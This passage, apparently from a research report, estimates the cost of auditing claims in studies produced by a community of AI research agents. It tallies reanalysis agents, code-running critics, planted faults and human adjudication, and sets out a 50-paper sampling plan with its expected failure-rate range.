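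The table estimates the cost of one run from published figures. Gao and Xiao's 150 analysts cost $1,558, or about $10.39 each. Their later system for reanalysing published papers cost a median of $56 per paper, which the table uses as a rough price for a critic that runs code. For the human fee, the table uses the $200 that each Red Team critic received.

| Step | Assumed work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
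| Fix the estimand | A person approves an agent's draft | Part of the human fee |
| Hide the result | Software removes the numbers and shuffles the labels | Negligible |
| Reanalyse in isolation | 30 agents at $10.39 | $312 |
| Criticise | Three critics at $56 | $168 |
| Plant faults | One extra paper for every five real ones | $34 |
| Settle disputes | One human fee | $200 |
| Total | | $714 |

Cheaper critics are available, since the 1,408 reviews in the agents' journal cost $52.65, or about four cents each. But those were mostly text-only reviews, which hardly distinguished faulty drafts from corrected ones. Selective replay would add about $1,075 for 640 reruns, more than doubling the total. It therefore makes sense only when a claim has survived the other steps and depends on its p-value.

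Checking just one claim from each of the agent community's 936 studies would cost about $668,000, at $714 per claim. Human time would be a tighter limit. If each claim took a person four hours, the work would take 3,744 hours, or about two years for one full-time adjudicator. The organisers could instead run the number-tracing program on every paper and the full protocol on one claim from each of 50 randomly chosen papers, for about $36,000 and 200 hours of human work. If 10 of the 50 claims failed, the failure rate among all the studies would probably be between 10% and 34%. Anyone who wanted to rely on one of the other 886 studies would still have to check it separately.
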